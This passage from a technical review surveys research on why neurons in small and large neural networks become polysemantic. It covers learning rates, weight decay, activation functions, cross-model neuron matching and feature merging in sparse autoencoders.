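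Finite steps also favour one sign of a coefficient over the other. Sanyal and colleagues call this preference the Drift, and each step contributes about (2/3)z³ to it for small z. Because z³ has the same sign as z, the Drift builds up while successive gradients share a sign and largely cancels when they alternate. The Gain grows in both cases. For z = 0.5 followed by z = −0.5, the Gain increases by about 0.58 in total and the contributions to the Drift cancel exactly. Early training can therefore build up a Drift that favours or opposes the sparse solution, while later oscillations at the edge of stability add mainly to the Gain.

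In one example, training with a learning rate of 0.3 gave a sparser solution than training with 0.4, and only the higher rate reached the edge of stability. Changing how the Gain was distributed across coordinates also improved sparse recovery at large rates. These results show that a large learning rate doesn't always favor sparsity, but they don't measure sharing, because two features can't share a neuron in this kind of network.

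Hofmann concludes that the learning rate shapes which representations gradient descent selects. In his model with two weights in a chain, oscillations reduce the imbalance between the weights and move them towards flatter minima. In wider linear networks, different directions become unstable at different learning rates. These effects change how a network represents its output, but again we can't infer from them which features share a neuron.

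*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) followed individual neurons in an image classifier trained at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001 on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue to the class. At the higher rate, after about ten steps, nearly all the neurons that depended more on the class than on colour remained that way until the end of training. Neurons that depended more on colour often changed. The paper suggests that errors on images where the colour points to the wrong class cause large updates that reset these neurons. This is evidence that large steps can change what a neuron responds to, but the measure only compares dependence on class and colour, so a neuron classed as depending on the digit could still respond to several digits.

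### Starting weights and the update rule

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) uses deep linear networks and other standard theoretical models to study when networks develop specialized or shared neurons. It identifies starting conditions that promote specialization by increasing the entropy of the outgoing weights and making the weights of the first and last layers unequal in scale. So both the overall scale of the starting weights and how it is divided between layers matter.

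A large learning rate could remove some of the benefit of a good initialization if unequal layers promote specialization and finite steps reduce the inequality. Both effects have support in small models, but the theory of specialization and the results on finite steps come from different networks, so the combination is untested.

The update rule can also change the learned weights. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks with 100 hidden neurons per layer to imitate a network with three, using ordinary gradient descent and two forms of mirror descent, which takes the gradient step in transformed coordinates. All three methods learned features, but the choice of transformation could make the weights sparse or dense. As with Adam and LAMB, a result found with one update rule may not hold for another.

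### Weight decay instead of an L1 penalty

Weight decay usually means a penalty on the squares of the weights. Its effect on the autoencoder is easy to calculate. Add ν|W_i|² for each feature, and suppose that feature i is the only one present in a fraction p_i of the inputs. Without interference, its encoding vector follows

dW_i/dt = 4p_i(1 − |W_i|²)W_i − 2νW_i.

Both terms point along W_i, so the penalty changes the vector's length but not its direction. All the weights of a feature shrink by the same percentage, so the penalty doesn't create winner-take-all competition. It also treats the neuron axes the same as any other direction.

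A feature can grow from small weights only if p_i exceeds ν/2. Weight decay therefore removes the rarest features first and leaves fewer features to pack into the layer. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) likewise found that smaller weight decay led to stronger superposition in a modified version of the toy autoencoder, where more features had encoding vectors of substantial length. The experiment used a version of the AdamW optimizer, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so the threshold ν/2 doesn't carry over exactly.

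Weight decay also affects existing pairs differently from an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty keeps an opposite-sign pair on one neuron even if the features occasionally occur together. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so the penalty does not change when both feature vectors rotate at constant length. To leading order, inputs containing both features can therefore separate the pair just as they do without a penalty. The features will then be at right angles, but each may still be spread over several neurons, because nothing aligns the vectors with individual neurons.

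### Small tests of initialization, penalties and noise

One informal experiment, published online, compared several of these settings in networks with eight features and hidden layers of 12 neurons, using ten random seeds per setting. A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden activations found a set of directions, and the score measured how much these directions overlapped, with more weight on important features. With an L1 penalty on the weights, the average score was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 1.45 between seeds.

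Starting with orthogonal weight matrices lowered the score by 7%. Replacing both the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, lowered it by 18%. When both networks used ReLU and the same noise, the L2 network's score was about 8% lower than the L1 network's. Noise with occasional large values raised the score by 5% in one comparison and lowered it by 2% in another.

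With ten seeds and this much variation, differences of 5 to 8% are too small to be convincing. The score also measures overlap between directions in a second network, not the number of features per neuron, and features can be orthogonal even if each is spread across many neurons. The L2 result is compatible with the calculation above but doesn't test it. The noise results are too weak to test the earlier prediction that the effect of noise depends on the shape of its distribution.

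### The choice of activation function

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* gives clearer numbers on the activation function. Its networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and were trained on data in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the output from one input coordinate. The researchers called a neuron specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely along the two directions relevant to one cluster. They then measured what share of the neuron's total squared activation across equally frequent clusters came from that cluster. The last column below is calculated from their averages over three runs.

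| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialized, share of active | More than half of activity from own cluster, share of specialized | Neurons meeting both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | about 400 |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | about 150 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | about 170 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | about 100 |

The "active" neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of total importance in the network. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two signals, one of which acts as a gate. The ReGLU gate can switch a neuron off completely outside its cluster, which probably explains why specialized ReGLU neurons respond so selectively.

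ReLU produces the most neurons that meet both criteria, but they make up only about 10% of its active neurons, compared with about 42% for ReGLU. GELU neurons often have weights aligned with a single cluster but still respond to other clusters. A neuron whose weights align with one feature is therefore not necessarily monosemantic, because the activation function and bias also determine which inputs it responds to.

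## How far the small-network results carry to larger trained networks

In a toy autoencoder, the weights show which features share a neuron and whether the layer had room for every feature. Nobody has a complete list of features for a trained language model, so several explanations are possible when a neuron responds to two unrelated things. The layer may have too few neurons, the starting weights may have led two features to the same neuron, or the features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues state in their 2026 survey of superposition that researchers have not measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

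### Telling accident from shortage

The small-network results suggest four tests.

| Test | If features share by accident | If features share for lack of room |
|---|---|---|
| Count features and neurons | at least as many neurons as features | more features than neurons |
| Train again from new starting weights | different features share | the same features share if the data favour it |
| Widen the layer, keeping the features fixed | shared neurons halve with each doubling | sharing ends once every feature can have a neuron |
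| Move one feature to a little-used neuron and retrain | loss does not rise | loss rises, because something else loses room |

Counting a layer's features is difficult because someone has to find them first. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of neuron labels is not enough to show that a layer is in superposition. That requires recovering more features from the layer than it has dimensions. A lower count is weaker evidence that the layer has spare dimensions, since the method may have missed some features.

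Comparing training runs is more practical. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the n²/(4m) law predicts about 64 shared pairs per run, out of 32,640 possible pairs. Two independent runs would have only about 0.13 pairs in common on average, so even a few recurring pairs would be evidence against pure accident. But finding different pairs in each run would not rule out a shortage of neurons, because when features are independent and equally frequent, the starting weights also decide which ones share a neuron in a crowded layer. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, share some patterns of interference between unrelated features, which suggests that some of this interference is not specific to one training run.

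The law assumes that the number of features stays fixed as a network widens, as it did in the toy experiment, but a wider real network may represent more features. The predicted fraction of shared neurons is (n/m)²/4 for n features and m neurons, so it stays the same if both double.

Separating two features that share a neuron would directly test whether sharing lowers the loss. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* came close to this test in small networks by changing the initial biases, which produced many more monosemantic neurons at a comparable loss. The same test in a language model would require moving a feature without disturbing the later layers that use it, then retraining long enough for those layers to adapt.

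Studies of larger models have covered parts of this list by comparing neurons between models and across model sizes. None of the studies described here varied width alone, or separated two features and then retrained the model.

### Neurons that recur in different models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. They ran the same inputs (about 10 million tokens of text or 50,000 images) through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons matched if each was the other's most correlated neuron. Untrained networks gave few matches and no trend with size.

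In trained networks, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from roughly 40,000 to 2 million neurons. At those exponents, the largest model would have 7 to 15 times as many matched neurons as the smallest, but about 50 times as many neurons overall, so the matched share would fall to between 14% and 31% of its value in the smallest model.

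The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. In the Pythia language models, their outgoing weights became more concentrated on a small set of words, while the average for the other neurons stayed near the level expected without such concentration. For the vision model OpenCLIP, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. The share judged monosemantic rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the rest.

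These judgements show a trend, not an exact count. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. Some individual neurons do pass a stricter test. Dravid and colleagues used one matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreement with the true labels, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript.

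To explain the growth, Dravid and colleagues treat selectivity as a limited resource, much as Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity. They rank features by importance and give the feature of rank r an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s_r compare the feature's signal in its best neuron with the signals of other features there. A network with N neurons then maximizes

Σ_r r^(−β) log(1 + s_r),

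while the sum of all s_r cannot exceed a constant times N. At the optimum, the marginal value r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) is equal for all features with positive s_r, so

s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r_0, and zero beyond it. The total is proportional to r_0^β when r_0 is large, which makes r_0 proportional to N^(1/β). The number of features isolated well enough to match across models grows at the same rate. A β between about 1.4 and 2 would give the observed exponents.

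This model assumes that features outnumber neurons, so its fit can't show that a shortage caused the sharing. Dravid and colleagues say they do not try to distinguish the possible causes, and they leave open how gradient descent would produce the pattern. Accidental sharing would also weaken matches between neurons in different models. Suppose a neuron in one model carries features 1 and 2 with opposite signs, and a neuron in another carries features 1 and 3 in the same way. If the features are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the two neurons is only 0.5, compared with 1 for two neurons dedicated to feature 1.

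The models also differed in architecture and often in training data. Dravid and colleagues mention earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues on small GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. That design comes closer to testing the effect of starting weights, but one would also have to identify the features on each neuron and check whether the same features share a neuron across seeds.

### Changes with size, depth and training

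*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 random neurons from each model size. For each neuron, it compared the scores for the feature with the highest average score to the scores for all inputs. The two sets of scores became harder to tell apart as models grew. This agrees with Dravid and colleagues' results, since a random sample would contain mostly unmatched neurons.

This result suggests that making language models larger has not made their typical neuron monosemantic. It doesn't test the n²/(4m) law's prediction that accidental sharing becomes rarer in wider layers, because a larger model usually has more layers as well as wider ones, and may represent more features.

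Polysemanticity can also vary with depth. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) gave each channel in a vision model a polysemanticity score, and the median channel in layer 4 scored higher than three quarters of the channels in layer 3. The paper attributes this to superposition, on the grounds that deeper layers have to pack complex concepts into few neurons, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

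Some counts use a much looser criterion. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) called a GPT-2 neuron polysemantic if it was among the most active 30% for more than one class in a dataset. With positive and negative film reviews as the two classes, more than 60% of the neurons most active for one class were also among the most active for the other. Random selection would give an overlap of 30%. Both classes also contain the ordinary vocabulary of film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to talk about actors could count as polysemantic.

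In two studies of language models, some neurons and features became more specialized during training. *TopK Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy of each neuron's responses in a 24-layer model modified to keep only the largest activations. Entropy is low when a neuron's responses concentrate on a few words or meanings. The lower end of the entropy range fell during training, and one neuron in layer 22 came to specialize in the concept "work". *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that features for ambiguous words at first responded to the word regardless of its meaning, and some later narrowed to its most prominent meaning.

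This specialization is compatible with both explanations of sharing. In the toy autoencoder with an L1 penalty, neurons become more selective even in runs where two features end up on the same neuron. To identify accidental sharing, researchers would need to follow pairs of features from the start of training and check whether their early weights predict which neuron they share.

### Neurons that respond to a word

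A count of polysemantic neurons also depends on the definition of a feature. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers is polysemantic if features are meanings, but monosemantic if the feature is the word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activations across pairs of sentences, using 407 nouns and verbs that have at least two clearly different meanings. Some pairs used the same word in different meanings, and others used different words for the same meaning. In all nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the pair shared a word than when it shared a meaning. They divided this difference by the gap in overlap between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2, the resulting fraction fell from 0.74 in the first layer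 to 0.29 in the last, so its deeper layers depend less on the form of the word.

The researchers then selected "form detectors", neurons that respond reliably to one word and more strongly to it than to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons responded about equally to the word's two meanings, with average activations less than half a standard deviation apart. Only 0.1% had averages more than two standard deviations apart.

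The figure doesn't support Ait Hou and Hwa's interpretation that the neurons flagged by polysemanticity measures are mostly word detectors, because it is a share of the neurons they had selected for responding to a word, not of all neurons counted as polysemantic. Their own correction gives a better estimate of the effect on the counts. When they adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for form detectors, 6.5% of the flagged GPT-2 neurons in layer 6 lost the label, and 10.4% did so on average across layers.

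They consider the correction conservative because it uses only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. They also report that, among inputs with ambiguous words only, about 57% of the pairs that activate a flagged neuron share a word form. The correction therefore removes some false cases, but it doesn't show whether the remaining neurons are shared because of a shortage or by accident.

Sparse autoencoders trained on a model's activations have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the units that were active on these words did not distinguish the words' meanings. In GPT-2, increasing the number of units from 32,000 to 128,000 hardly changed this share, which went from 31.7% to 32.6% in the first layer and from 28.9% to 25.9% in the last.

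If these units mixed meanings because of chance collisions, having four times as many units should reduce the mixing, provided the features stayed the same. The result fits better with units that represent the word itself. However, a larger autoencoder may also learn more features, so this comparison doesn't rule out chance collisions.

### Why sparse autoencoders merge features

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small trained network, and its units can merge features for reasons of their own. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* calculates when merging reduces its error. In the paper's toy setting, each concept present in the input adds a vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular. The autoencoder has no biases, and each unit writes a concept either fully or not at all. If S is the set of concepts present and Ŝ the set in the reconstruction, the expected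 squared error is the average of

|S| + |Ŝ| − 2|S ∩ Ŝ|,

which counts the concepts that the reconstruction leaves out or wrongly adds.

If there are three concepts, i, j and k, and two units that can both be active, the autoencoder can either give j and k a unit each and leave out i, or use one unit for i and j together and the other for k. Merging i and j reduces the error by 1 whenever both are present and raises it by 1 whenever j is present without i. Merging is therefore better if i is present in more than half of the inputs that contain j.

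Two independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs satisfy this condition, which is why the paper holds joint occurrence responsible instead of correlation. That conclusion depends on the missing bias, as a short calculation shows. Let the unit for j write any amount of i. Without a bias, the best amount is the probability of i given j, so some mixing lowers the error even when the concepts rarely coincide. The threshold of one half appears only because the toy setting restricts this amount to 0 or 1. With an output bias, the autoencoder can supply the average level of i on every input. The best amount for j's unit to add is then

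P(i | j) − P(i | not j),

which is zero for independent concepts. The paper's general definition of a sparse autoencoder includes an output bias, so correlation may matter more in practice than the toy result suggests.

Limiting how many units can be active at once can favour merging concepts into one unit, even when every concept could have its own. If only one unit may be active and two concepts occur together, a merged unit reproduces both, while separate units can reproduce only one of them.

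By contrast, in the toy autoencoder from the earlier sections, two features can share a neuron without error only if they never occur together. The table compares the squared errors when each feature equals 1.

| Arrangement | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Both features | Active units for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs on one neuron | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One merged unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
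| Two separate units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Features with opposite signs cancel when both are present. A merged unit represents the two features as a single combination, which works when both are present but makes an error when one is missing. Opposite signs therefore work better for features that rarely occur together, and merging works better for features that often do. Merging helps because one active unit adds less to the loss than two, which is also why the toy autoencoder favoured equal signs at very high frequencies.

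Merging need not come from the starting weights. In one of the paper's experiments, a sparse autoencoder with three units, at most two of them active at once, trained on four perpendicular concepts that were each present with probability 0.2. The units began close to one concept each, but training turned them towards mixtures. The error fell below the lowest that monosemantic units could achieve with the same number active. The units therefore mixed concepts because doing so lowered the loss, unlike an accidental pair, which persists without any such advantage.

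This makes it harder to use sparse autoencoders to count the features in a larger network. If an autoencoder unit merges two features, the count is too low, and the merging may have happened in the autoencoder rather than in the network under study.

Common measures of interpretability may not detect merged features. According to the paper's theory, tighter limits on both error and the number of active units should force more features to merge. The paper checked whether nine existing measures ranked pairs of autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma in the order the theory predicts. One measure, which uses a language model to judge descriptions of units, reversed this order in 89% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, the theory concerns the least polysemantic autoencoder possible within each limit, and a trained one may not be close to that optimum, so a reversed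 order is a reason to doubt the measure but doesn't prove it wrong.

### How early a unit's role becomes predictable

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, asked how early it is possible to tell which units of a sparse autoencoder will become interpretable. The autoencoders were trained for 20,000 steps on activations from layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160M. Yang scored each unit by its purity, the extent to which it responds to a single part of speech. Units in the top tenth after 1,000 steps had an average purity of 0.82 at the end of training, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance.

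The rank correlation between early and final purity was about 0.41 across three seeds, and between 0.26 and 0.41 for autoencoders with 256 to 8,192 units. Early purity therefore helps predict final purity, but leaves most of the variation in the final ranking unexplained. Purity is also a coarse measure, because a unit that responds to many unrelated nouns can score highly.

Yang explains the timing by a bifurcation, a change in which a fixed point loses stability and new stable states appear. The calculation uses a clustering model with K centres attached to the network's activations. If all the centres lie at the average activation, they are at a fixed point. The Hessian eigenvalue for moving them apart along a direction with variance σ² is

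(β/K)(1 − βσ²),

where β is now the inverse of the variance assumed within each cluster. Once β exceeds 1/σ² for the direction of greatest variance, the eigenvalue becomes negative and the centres can separate, just as small weights grow away from a saddle.

The algebra is correct, but it describes the attached clustering model, which reads from the network without influencing its training. That model's centres are not the units of the sparse autoencoder, so the calculation doesn't show that a bifurcation in the autoencoder's own loss decides what those units represent. The early prediction of purity is a separate measurement and doesn't depend on this explanation.

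That prediction resembles early alignment in small ReLU networks, where Pinson found that a neuron's starting angle indicated its final size. In Yang's experiment, purity before the proposed bifurcation had almost no predictive value, with a rank correlation of about 0.03. The starting weights may still matter, since purity measures what a unit responds to at that moment, not which way training will turn it.
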